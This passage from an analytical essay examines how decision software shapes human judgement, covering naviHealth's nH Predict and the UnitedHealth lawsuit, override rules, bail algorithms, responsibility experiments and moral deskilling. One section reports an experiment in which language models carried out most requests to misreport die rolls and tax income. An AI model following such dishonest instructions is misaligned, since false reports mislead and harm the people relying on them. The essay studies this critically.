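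More than a year passed before a federal judge found that the insurer's conclusion was "at best, speculative" and that the insurer owed Walter for over three weeks of treatment. While she fought the refusal, she spent her life savings and had to enrol in Medicaid, the public scheme for people with low incomes. The program had not necessarily malfunctioned. An average of 16.6 days implies that many similar patients stayed longer, and the notes gave good reasons to think Walter would be one of them.

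UnitedHealth Group, the largest American health insurer, bought naviHealth in May 2020, so UnitedHealth's ownership and the targets that followed cannot explain what happened to Walter. Former employees told Ross and Herman that the estimate had been a useful guide before the purchase and became a deadline afterwards. One former medical reviewer described the new approach as "basically not using your clinical judgment". Several former employees still thought the program was helpful and blamed the way managers applied it.

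According to internal documents from 2022, case managers had a target of keeping their patients' stays within 3% of the days nH Predict estimated. In 2023 the target fell to less than 1%. Managers applied it to each case manager's patients as a group, so ten patients with a combined estimate of 100 days could stay for no more than 101 days in total.

Suppose each of the 27 patients in a full caseload has an estimate of 17 days, or 459 days in total. A margin of 1% allows fewer than five extra days for all 27 together. LeadingAge, an association of nursing homes and other care providers, told a Senate inquiry about a patient with an estimate of 13.2 days whose doctors had prescribed intravenous medicine for 16 days beyond that. One such patient would add more than three times the extra days allowed for the whole group, and would exceed the older 3% target too.

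A case manager could then meet the target only if other patients left early. The 2023 document counted "short stays", which happen when patients choose to recover at home or soon return to hospital. Under that method, a patient who got worse and went back to hospital after three days would have improved the case manager's figure.

NaviHealth does not deny that the 1% target existed. A spokesperson said that the target used company-wide data, was one of several performance measures, and did not apply to any individual patient's care. The spokesperson also said that if a case manager missed it, supervisors would look more closely at the possible reasons. The dispute is therefore about how managers used the target, and there is less evidence about that. Ross and Herman's report on the targets draws on documents and three former employees, two of whom were anonymous.

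The third, occupational therapist Amber Lynch, said the company dismissed her in 2023 for missing her performance goals, including the one for length of stay. But she had also missed paperwork deadlines, so her dismissal is weak evidence that missing the length-of-stay target could by itself get someone fired. She recalled a man recovering from knee surgery who still couldn't climb the stairs at home when his discharge date arrived. Her manager told her to ask whether the nursing home had taught him to go up and down the steps sitting down. Medicare's own rules did not seem to Lynch to support a longer stay, so she might have had trouble getting one even without the program.

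A target like this also makes it harder to find out whether the estimates are accurate. If the insurer stops paying on the predicted day, most patients will leave at about that time, and the prediction will look accurate. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, told Ross and Herman that length of stay is not "some biological variable". Some patients leave because they can't afford another week, so a program that learns from their records may underestimate how long the next patient needs.

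#### What the insurer says, and what the court has to decide

UnitedHealth says that nH Predict does not decide anyone's coverage. In UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), its lawyers describe about 2,000 care coordinators, most of whom review patients already in care, and about 122 medical directors. The coordinators are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals who can approve care. Only the medical directors, who are physicians, can refuse it, and the lawyers say these directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. The coordinators use the program to plan discharges and to help set the date of each patient's next review. These claims rest on declarations by the company's own staff.

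Even on this account, the program influences when somebody asks whether a patient should leave. The reported target also applied to the coordinators, who can approve longer stays. A coordinator who approves another week adds seven days to her own total, but if she is unsure, she can refer the case to a physician, who may refuse it. This arrangement can lead to more refusals even if no coordinator refuses anyone.

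Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota in 2023. In the parties' joint *Amended Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), the plaintiffs allege that the company forces its nurses and physicians to follow the program precisely, and the company answers that physicians made the decisions. A judge had dismissed five of the seven claims in February 2025, mostly because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining two concern the insurance contract, in which UnitedHealth stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions about care.

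That question is narrower than whether anyone exercised ethical judgement, but the two may overlap. If the evidence shows that physicians confirmed the program's date without reading the file, the court will have to rule on whether that counts as a decision under the contract.

In March 2026 the plaintiffs won access to much of the evidence they would need. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires the company to hand over performance review, pay and discipline records for its care coordinators and medical directors, going back to November 2017. The company must also produce documents from its AI Review Board, an internal body that oversees the program, but it does not have to disclose the source code or data. The magistrate judge expressly left the question of whether UnitedHealth uses nH Predict to make coverage decisions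 for later.

Her order also cites a 2024 Senate report, according to which UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This is consistent with the plaintiffs' case, but it doesn't show that the program caused the increase, because naviHealth took over the reviewing at the same time, with its own staff, training and managers.

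The case is still some way from a verdict. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, UnitedHealth Group denies the main allegations and notes that no court has certified the lawsuit as a class action. The plaintiffs have until 14 October to disclose their experts, according to the court's *Minute Entry* (2026) for 1 September. A year earlier, the plaintiffs had proposed to be ready for trial in September 2027, but several deadlines have slipped since.

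Insurers' financial motive makes it harder to draw conclusions about the software. KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* reports that a naviHealth spokesperson said the program's predictions "are estimates only", while the company boasted on its website of saving insurers money by restricting care. Insurers refused claims long before they had algorithms, and UnitedHealth might have set some limit on nursing home stays without one. The software may have served a purpose that insurers already had, as Arendt argued about the methods of the Vietnam advisers.

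People without any such target can also get these cases wrong. Dolores Millam, another patient in Wisconsin, broke her leg in 2020 and received an estimate of 15 days. UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance business, stopped paying a couple of days after the estimated period ended, although she could not put weight on the leg and staff were moving her with a hoist. Livanta, an outside organisation that hears Medicare appeals and had no naviHealth target to meet, agreed with the insurer that she did not need daily skilled care. A judge later disagreed with both and ordered payment in full.

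The program added a precise estimate of each patient's length of stay. A manager can easily ask for shorter stays, but it is hard to discipline a nurse for being too generous in general. With an estimate for every patient, the manager can add up the extra days each nurse has allowed and ask her to explain them.

### Reasons required only for disagreement

The UK Home Office puts a smaller pressure on officials through the form they fill in. Its Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases tool recommends what officials should do next about people who may have no right to remain in the country. *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2024), by the campaign group Privacy International, discusses documents the group obtained through freedom of information requests. These show that officials must write an explanation only when they reject a recommendation. The Home Office has replied that the tool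 follows fixed rules and helps to prioritise work, and that a caseworker reviews every recommendation.

The form may weaken the caseworker's review. If accepting takes one click and rejecting takes ten minutes, an official who is 60% sure that the recommendation is wrong may still accept it on a busy afternoon. The disclosed documents show that the rule exists, but not how it affects decisions. In Beck and colleagues' greenhouse gas experiment, however, having to type in a correction made people reject fewer suggestions, both correct and incorrect ones.

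It is reasonable to make officials justify an override. The Dutch official who decided that a student with a car needed no grant would have been embarrassed to write that down. A written reason also lets a supervisor notice when several officials are correcting the same fault in the program. But a decision to agree with the program can be just as prejudiced or careless, and if officials have to explain only their overrides, they learn that the organisation expects them to agree.

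NaviHealth trained its case managers to put the same burden on nursing homes. If a nurse argued that a patient could not safely leave, a training document told case managers to reply, in part, that the program had compared the patient with similar people around the country. It then suggested asking, "Why would this patient be any different?" A spokesperson said the company wanted to draw out evidence that would justify a longer stay.

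That question is a good one when asked sincerely, because it invites the nurse to give a reason that the program left out. It becomes an obstacle when no answer would be good enough. In 2021, staff complained that physicians had stopped payment for patients who were still receiving intravenous antibiotics, which Medicare's rules define as skilled care. The antibiotics were a difference that anyone could check, and the staff said they had recorded it clearly.

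Police in Spain use a program called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported a violent partner will suffer further violence, and the result affects how much protection she gets. Officers who disagree with the score may raise it but not lower it. In *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), the Éticas Foundation reported that officers kept the automatic score in 95% of cases.

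The rule makes the 95% figure hard to interpret, although critics often cite it as evidence that officers defer to the program. An officer who thinks a score is too high has to leave it alone, so she appears in the statistics as agreeing. The rule sensibly aims to stop an officer who doubts a woman's story from reducing her protection. Its designers accepted that some women would get protection they didn't need in order to prevent some deaths.

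The worrying cases are women whose score is too low and whose officer could have raised it. The 95% includes both these women and every woman the program assessed correctly, and the percentage alone doesn't show how many are in each group.

### Protection from blame

If things go wrong, an official who followed a recommendation can point to it, while one who rejected it has only her own reasons, however good. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people judged harmful inaction less severely than harmful action, even when the outcomes were the same. Where a recommendation takes effect unless somebody intervenes, following it may look like inaction, but overriding it is plainly an action.

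Alex Albright studied how such protection might affect bail in the working paper *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*. American judges who release a defendant before trial can face public anger if that person commits a violent crime, but few people learn when a judge detains someone who would have caused no trouble. In 2011 Kentucky added a recommendation to its bail risk scores to release defendants with low or moderate scores without requiring money. It made no such recommendation for those with high scores.

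Albright wanted to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the information in the score, so she compared defendants just below and just above the boundary between moderate and high risk, before and after the change. The two groups are nearly equally risky, so judges have little reason to treat them differently based on the score. If judges start to do so only once the recommendations begin, the recommendation is the likely cause.

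In these marginal cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 40% more common. For example, if judges would otherwise have released 50 of every 100 such defendants without money bail, they would release 70 with the recommendation. In Albright's interpretation, the recommendation helped protect judges from blame, because they could say they had followed the state's advice if a defendant committed another crime.

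The design provides good evidence that a recommendation can change decisions beyond the effect of any information it contains. It provides weaker evidence that judges deferred to avoid blame, since they might have deferred because they took the recommendation as a sign of what the legislature wanted, or because following it was the quickest way through a long list of hearings.

The result also casts doubt on some critics' assumption that protection from blame always makes decisions worse. If judges had been requiring money bail from harmless defendants because they feared bad press, they were already deciding cases for an irrelevant reason. The recommendation may have let them act on their own view of the defendant. Whether the extra releases were the right ones depends partly on how accurate judges are when they depart from a score.

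Protection from blame pushes the official with the hospital letter towards refusal. If she overrides the program and pays a claim that turns out to be false, an auditor will find her name on the payment. If she confirms a wrong refusal, she can say that the program recommended it. Protection from blame made Kentucky's judges more lenient but would make her harsher, so its effect depends heavily on which decision it protects.

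### Telling agreement from deference

All four pressures give people a reason to follow recommendations they doubt, but a high rate of agreement does not prove that they did so. If Spanish officers working without the program would have chosen its score in 93% of cases, deference could explain little of their 95% agreement. If they would have chosen it in only 70%, the program might have changed about a quarter of all assessments. Either figure is compatible with what the audit found. To determine which is closer to the truth, a researcher needs officers' own assessments from before they see the score, or cases in which the program is known to be wrong.

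In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff answer calls about possible child abuse and decide which ones to investigate. A program gives each call a risk score. For a time, a technical fault made the program miscalculate some of the information it used, so staff saw scores that were too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, compares the scores staff saw with the correct ones.

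Staff were less likely to follow the program when it showed a wrong score, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to override it, which is a heavier demand than a written explanation. Their decisions had changed after the county introduced the program, so they were not simply ignoring it. They seem to have used the score as one piece of evidence and noticed when it did not fit the rest. They had often heard information from the caller that the program did not have.

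This is the best field evidence against the claim that software and override rules together end judgement, because the staff were doing their real jobs and nobody had told them to look for mistakes. But the researchers counted a score as wrong only when it differed from what the program should have calculated. A correctly calculated score can still be wrong about a child, and we don't know from this study how well staff would have caught that kind of error. The study also mentions no target for Allegheny's staff to match the score, so the comparison with naviHealth suggests that an approval rule may matter less than what managers measure, although the two organisations differ in too many other ways to prove it.

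The records that UnitedHealth must now produce could allow a closer test of whether physicians looked beyond the program's estimate. Among patients who had reached their predicted discharge date, the test would compare those who still needed intravenous medicine with those who didn't. This would be more informative than checking whether refusals cluster around that date, because the company says that its coordinators use the program to schedule reviews, and refusals naturally come at reviews. If physicians extended payment for most of the patients who needed the medicine, they were responding to a reason that the estimate had left out, and the company's account would look much stronger. If they stopped payment about equally often in both groups, the need for medicine would have made no difference to the decision, just as the hospital letter made none to the official who saw only "cleared".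 Comparing the same figures for 2019, 2022 and 2023 might also show whether physicians and coordinators took less account of such needs as the target tightened.

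## Whether people feel less responsible when software limits their choices

The critics' fifth premise is that people acting with permission feel less responsible, and so look less hard for reasons the permission leaves out. For example, an official who thinks of refusing a disability claim as the program's act rather than her own may not bother to open the hospital letter. UnitedHealth's records may show whether its physicians took account of a patient's medicine, but not whether they felt responsible for stopping payment.

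### The drone experiment

The closest experimental model of software giving permission comes from *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), in which 274 people online supervised a simulated self-flying delivery drone. In each of ten videos, the drone ran into trouble, such as strong wind or a low battery, and participants had seven seconds to choose what it should do. The screen always showed six actions, including flying higher and landing immediately. One group could click any of them. For the other groups, a simulated AI greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one.

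In the first nine videos, the action that would save the drone was always available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants would have one to judge. They then rated their agreement with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 to 7.

Participants with one action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, and the other three groups did not differ detectably. Participants with one action also felt they had done less to cause the crash and understood it less well. They did not hold the developer more responsible than the other groups did. It is less clear whether they blamed the AI more, because Faas and colleagues write in their summary that these ratings did not change, but in their results they report a difference between the one-action and six-action groups.

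The participants with only one available action resemble a clerk who can only send out the program's decision. The official in the disability case can approve or refuse, so she is more like the participants with two actions, and this experiment gives no reason to think that she would feel less responsible. But the AI did not recommend one of the two remaining actions over the other, so the experiment did not test how a word like "cleared" affects someone who still has a choice.

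The participants with two actions also had a real decision to make. *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on the same experiment, explains that the wrong actions left available were the ones people had chosen most often in a previous study. People might feel differently if software left them one sensible action and one absurd one.

Limiting the choice to one action also improved accuracy, but only because that action was always correct in the nine videos that counted, so anyone who clicked it in time saved the drone. Leaving two or four actions did not clearly improve accuracy compared with leaving all six. Faas and colleagues see a trade-off, since the software made the drone safer only when it left people no choice, which also made them feel less responsible. If the AI had sometimes left only a wrong action, the one-action group could not have corrected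 it.

No available action could have saved the drone in the last video, so it was reasonable for the one-action group to feel less responsible for the crash. The other participants felt more responsible, apparently because they had been able to choose. An organisation could therefore make its staff feel responsible by offering them choices that don't affect the outcome.

The groups' experience before the last video may also explain part of the result. Participants with one action had seen the AI's choice succeed nine times, while many of the others had already crashed drones they could have saved. Those mistakes may have made some of them feel responsible for the last crash.

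The experiment has other limits. The participants were not experts, no real drone crashed, and the measure of responsibility was a single statement about their own feelings. Participants could also reject every action, although this could not save the drone. The figures for the four groups add up to 50 such rejections, while the discussion gives 44, but either total is fewer than one in fifty decisions.

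In the 2024 report, participants with only one available action felt less autonomous and found the task less meaningful than those who had a choice, and these differences grew over the ten rounds. Among participants who had a choice, those who felt more autonomous made more accurate decisions, by about five percentage points for each extra point on the seven-point autonomy scale. Feeling autonomous may have helped them concentrate, or doing well may have made them feel in control.

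People do not always accept the decisions of software that limits their choices. Faas and colleagues cite a case study of loan officers whose main tasks were to enter data into an AI system and tell applicants what it had decided. Some officers began to manipulate the data to influence the decisions. They were still using their own judgement, but nobody could examine their reasons. The record would look the same whether an officer changed a figure to help a deserving applicant or a friend.

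### How vague instructions make cheating easier

People can also hand over part of a decision by telling software what result they want and letting it work out how to get there. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested whether this makes people less honest. Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes earned 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and others had a simple program do it, giving it instructions in one of three ways.

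| How participants gave instructions | What they had to do to cheat | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| None (they reported the rolls themselves) | Report a false number | 95% |
| Explicit rules | Tell the program which false number to report for a roll | About 75% |
| Examples | Choose training data in which some reports were higher than the rolls | About 50% |
| A goal | Move a dial from "maximize accuracy" towards "maximize profit" | About 15% |

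The shares were almost the same in a second study, in which participants could choose whether to use the program and about half did.

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by two conflicting motives. Most people would like the extra money from cheating, but they also want to think of themselves as honest and to have others think so. A participant who writes the rule "if the roll is 1, report 6" can see that she is ordering a lie. If she turns a dial towards profit instead, she states only a goal and the program works out which numbers to falsify, so she can get the money and still tell herself that she never asked anyone to lie.

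A benefits manager could set a program to minimise overpayments, and the program might do this by refusing everyone who missed an assessment, including people who were in hospital. The manager would probably never write a rule to refuse people who were in hospital, but she doesn't have to if she can set a goal instead. Likewise, naviHealth's length-of-stay target let managers ask for shorter stays without naming a patient who should leave.

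The 15% figure needs some caution because the dial had seven settings and the researchers counted only the one at the "accuracy" end as honest. Someone choosing at random would have counted as honest about 14% of the time. Some participants may have chosen a middle setting because it looked like a sensible compromise, with no clear intention to cheat. The main results held when Köbis and colleagues analysed the size of the reported numbers instead, but a compromise setting would raise those numbers too. The researchers also asked participants about their moral emotions and found no clear pattern, so the idea that people felt less guilty with the vaguer methods is inferred from their behaviour.

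These results give defenders of compliance some support. A regime that makes people write down how software must treat each kind of case keeps them from relying on vague instructions, and far more participants were honest when they gave the software explicit rules than when they gave it a goal. Still, about a quarter of those who wrote rules cheated, compared with one in twenty of those who reported for themselves, a difference Köbis and colleagues had not expected.

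In a later experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and a machine to carry out. Participants asked for some cheating in about a quarter of the instructions, and did not ask for detectably more of it from machines than from people. In a similar experiment on declaring income, where the tax went to the Red Cross, participants asked machines to declare 82.9% of the income on average, slightly less than the 85.0% they asked human agents to declare. Vagueness therefore seems to matter more than whether the agent is a machine.

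Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of requests to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models carried out about 95% of these requests in the die task and 60% in the tax task. A general reminder about honesty usually did less to stop the models than an explicit ban on misreporting. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now several generations old, so these rates may not apply to current models.

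This suggests that software could also remove ethical judgement from a decision without making anyone feel less responsible. If a manager gives ten clerks a dishonest order, several may refuse. If she replaces them with a program that obeys, nobody is left to object. However, the sums in these experiments were tiny, and participants cheated for their own benefit, whereas an official who wrongly refuses a claim usually saves some time at most.

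### Whether people lose moral skills they don't use

People who leave decisions to software for years might get worse at making them, an effect that no short experiment could detect. The philosopher Shannon Vallor calls this moral deskilling. In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015), she compares it with how automation made the practical knowledge of machinists and other skilled workers less valuable in the twentieth century.

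*The Future of Military Virtue* (Vallor, 2013), which concerns automated weapons, sets out the argument more fully. Vallor starts from Aristotle's view that people acquire virtues by practice. Someone becomes honest by telling the truth many times, at first with guidance from an honest person, and gradually learns whom to tell, when and how. Such practice teaches people to recognise what a particular situation requires. In Vallor's view, studying ethics textbooks or the laws of war is not enough, and simulations probably aren't either.

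A soldier who supervises an automated weapon practises a much narrower skill, because she only approves or vetoes what it proposes, sometimes within a fraction of a second. But she needs the expertise that comes from having made such decisions herself to veto wisely. If Vallor is right, human oversight may work well at first and then decline. A benefits official who decided claims for ten years before the program was introduced knows what a good reason for missing an assessment looks like, but a successor who has only confirmed recommendations may not.

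Vallor adds that deskilling doesn't require automation. Armed forces could produce it by encouraging officers to replace moral reasoning with "legalistic templates" and decision trees, so the argument is relevant to compliance in general, including paper checklists. But Vallor thinks that whether a particular technology has this effect is an empirical question, and that some technology could improve moral skills, for example by giving soldiers feedback on how well their decisions fit norms of restraint.

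*Rage against the authority machines*, a paper on AI moral advisers, sets out Vallor's argument that losing moral skills matters even if a machine does the job better, because these skills are valuable in themselves as part of a virtuous character. On this view, map-reading is different because it is only useful for getting somewhere, and few people mind losing it as long as their phone works. Someone who doesn't accept Vallor's argument can still want officials to keep their moral skills, because otherwise nobody may notice when the program is wrong.

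Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, argues that technology is more likely to cause ethical deskilling by changing what institutions can do than by preventing individuals from developing the right traits. For example, a benefits agency might close the office that used to telephone hospitals. Its officials' judgement would be as good as before, but they could no longer get the information they needed, and ethics training would not help.

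Practice can also make people worse if nobody corrects them. The Dutch officials who gave girls smaller grants because girls could sew had plenty of practice at using discretion. Vallor's account requires feedback from people who already have the skill, but an agency that has never had such people can't provide it.

#### Evidence from colonoscopy

The best-known evidence that professionals lose skill after using AI comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland who were looking for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. From late 2021 the centres used an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, but switched it off on some days. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before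 the system was introduced with those in the three months after.

The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 examinations after, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change.

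The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so something else that changed over those months may have caused the fall. Even if AI did cause it, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They had nearly 28 years' experience on average, so they seem unlikely to have forgotten how to recognise an adenoma in three months. They may instead have got used to the system's help and searched less attentively on the days without it.

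A later trial in Norway found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% after, a difference small enough to be chance. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had AI. Their rate afterwards was 36.3%, which was not significantly different from their starting rate after adjustment for differences between patients.

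The Norwegian trial doesn't rule out deskilling. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period, and ordinary learning over the months could have hidden a loss of skill. The trial's doctors also stopped using AI completely, while those in Poland switched between days with and without it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) even reports that learning with AI improved trainees' later examinations, though it covered only six doctors.

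All of this research is about detecting something on a screen, where a laboratory can often confirm whether the doctor was right. A doctor could become worse at finding growths but remain just as good at deciding whether a frail patient should have the examination at all. The Polish result makes it more plausible that unused abilities decline, but it is not evidence that ethical judgement declines.

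#### The missing test of moral skill

Researchers do not appear to have tested directly whether relying on software makes people worse at ethical judgement. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) finds that conceptual and narrative reviews dominate the literature on moral deskilling. The nearest thing to a test it mentions is a classroom study, whose modest result is consistent with the idea that AI displaced human contact and reflective work.

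Several experiments test a related question, whether AI advice influences moral judgements. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) found that it did, even when people knew the advice came from a chatbot, and that people underestimated the effect. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) found that AI models can shape moral judgements by giving reasons for their answers. Neither result shows a loss of skill, since a good argument can also change people's minds.

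*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, gives some evidence against a lasting effect. Robot advisers influenced people's choices about as much as human advisers did, but people often moved back towards their original preferences when they received different advice. After working with the robots for some time, they could still give moral reasons for their decisions, citing outcomes, duties, trust and their own values.

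A direct test of moral deskilling would follow two similar groups of officials for a year or more, one deciding claims unaided and the other confirming a program's recommendations. Both groups would then decide the same new claims without the program, some with a hospital letter and some without. If the groups had responded equally to such a letter at the start, but it now changed fewer decisions in the group that had used the program, that would be good evidence of deskilling. The researchers would not have to agree on the right answer to every claim.

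### Feeling responsible, acting responsibly and being responsible

Feeling responsible is different from acting responsibly and from being responsible. An official may feel responsible for claimants and worry about them every evening, yet never open their letters. A colleague who feels very little but reads every page because that is the job acts more responsibly. Whether someone is responsible depends on whether others can rightly hold her to account, which philosophers usually tie to what she caused and what she was in a position to know.

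Faas and colleagues measured how responsible participants felt, and those who felt more responsible for the last crash could not have prevented it. In the study by Köbis and colleagues, which measured behaviour, a participant who turned the dial to "maximize profit" caused the false reports and would be just as responsible for them even if she felt no guilt.

The fifth premise depends on a link that neither experiment tested, that people who feel less responsible put less effort into looking for reasons. The one-action group did decide faster, but they had nothing to choose between. The link is plausible, but an agency that wants to know whether its officials act responsibly would learn more by counting how many open the hospital letter than by asking how responsible they feel.

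## What human judgement adds, and when rules do better

An official who opens the hospital letter helps the claimant only if she then decides better than the program would have. Critics who complain that permissions displace ethical judgement often assume that the judgement was good. Some of the best tests of that assumption come from American bail hearings, where judges decide whether to release people before trial. Most judges, though not all, do poorly in these tests.

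### How accurate and consistent people are

Psychologists have compared professionals' impressions with statistical formulas since the 1950s, and Engstrom (2024), in *The Automated State*, argues that most debates about government AI come back to that comparison. Formulas do well partly because they give the same answer to the same facts. *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, examines unwanted variation between judgements that ought to agree. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan applies the idea to criminal courts, where different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently and a single judge varies from day to day.

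Noise is evidence of error even when nobody knows the right answer. If five officials read the woman's file, and three would refuse her claim while two would pay it, at least two of them are wrong. Their agency might never notice, because the decisions of strict and lenient officials can average out to a reasonable refusal rate.

*Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes a model that researchers trained to predict what judges would decide rather than what defendants would do. The model did better than the judges at reducing crime, probably because it learned their usual practice without their day-to-day variation. If so, the judges could have improved just by applying the same principles more consistently.

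Judges' error rates are harder to measure because their decisions determine which outcomes researchers can observe. Researchers can see whether a released defendant misses his court date or commits a crime, but not what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Benefits agencies have a similar problem, since they seldom find out whether someone they refused was entitled to the money unless that person appeals.

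Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, partly avoided this problem by studying courts that assign cases to judges more or less at random, so that strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. The researchers knew how the people released by lenient judges had later behaved, so they could let an algorithm choose which of them to jail until it had jailed as many as a strict judge would. In one simulation, the algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people as the judges had, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. Either way, it could also reduce racial disparities. These upper estimates assume that a court always follows the algorithm, but real judges would sometimes depart from it.

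Some programs predict only slightly better than people. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* cites an experiment by Dressel and Farid, in which 400 people online each read 50 short descriptions of real defendants and predicted who would commit another crime within two years. They were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS, the program in the *Loomis* case. Most had little or no expertise in criminal justice, but they also had tidy summaries and no crowded courtroom, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well judges predict at work.

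### What judges achieve when they override an algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied about 60 bail judges in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention, and the judges could override it for any reason. They did so in 18% of cases, and in more than half of those where it recommended detention.

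A judge may override an algorithm because she is more lenient than its designers or because she thinks its estimate of the defendant's risk is wrong. To separate the two, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm set to release the same share of defendants. In an invented example, a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 14 of the 80 miss court or get arrested again. If only 12 of the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores would have done so, she chose worse than the algorithm, and leniency can't explain the difference because both release rates are the same.

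By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen at random. On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points. The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

These figures depend on estimates of what jailed defendants would have done if released. Assuming that all of them would have behaved makes 98% of the judges look worse than the algorithm, while assuming that none would have makes no judge look worse. The researchers narrowed this range by using the nearly random assignment of judges, and several other methods of calculation gave similar results.

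The skilled judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the less skilled ones did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. An agency therefore can't find its best decision-makers by counting overrides. In a survey, the skilled judges gave more weight to mental health, addiction and money, none of which the algorithm used, while the less skilled judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also overreacted to bad news, jailing more low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release.

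Software would have replaced the decisions defendants actually got from these judges, rather than those of an ideal judge. Critics of compliance could still object that these decisions did not show ethical judgement at its best. The judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, and they seldom asked the defendant anything. The law also required them to consider only the risk of missed court dates and new arrests, so the study tested their predictions and not their sense of justice.

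Angelova and colleagues cite mixed results from other fields. Managers who often overrode hiring advice from an algorithm or test ended up with worse employees, and many physicians who departed from atrial fibrillation guidelines did no better than chance. Yet physicians and their close relatives are less likely than other people to follow medication guidelines, perhaps because they know more about medication.

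Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) found in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that a judge predicted missed court dates and violent crime better than a formula would have alone. In Dane County, Wisconsin, they randomly chose the bail cases in which the judge would see a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a formula based on age and criminal history. The judge could require cash bail or release the defendant without it. The judge's decisions matched the formula's in 69.9% of cases without the recommendation and 75.5% with it, but they did not become more accurate. The formula tended to recommend cash bail for people who would have stayed out of trouble.

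The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they tested only who was better at ranking defendants by risk. In Dane County, the formula recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, and the judge required it in about 25%. The formula's cut-off partly reflects how much misconduct a county is willing to tolerate, and a county that sets that tolerance too low will jail too many people even if the formula ranks them well. Part of the judge's advantage may therefore have come from using a better cut-off.

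### Why adding a reviewer can add errors

Most high-stakes systems use both human judgement and software. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a medium to large improvement. But it did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were concentrated in tasks where people had to decide between fixed options.

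The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better to begin with. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. When people in the same experiment classified pictures of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. If they are right, human oversight works best when the overseer could have done the job without the AI.

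The comparison is demanding, because an agency doesn't always know in advance whether its staff or its software will do better. People may also be able to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the same research and found tentative evidence that results were better when participants were told whether their answers had been right.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, with 420 newer papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and again did worse than whichever of the two performed better alone, by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 measurements included AI working alone, so the second figure is based on much less data. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers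 at each stage. The pattern is still close to the earlier one. People and AI did relatively better when they handled different parts of a task, although the analysis can't establish that dividing the work caused the improvement.

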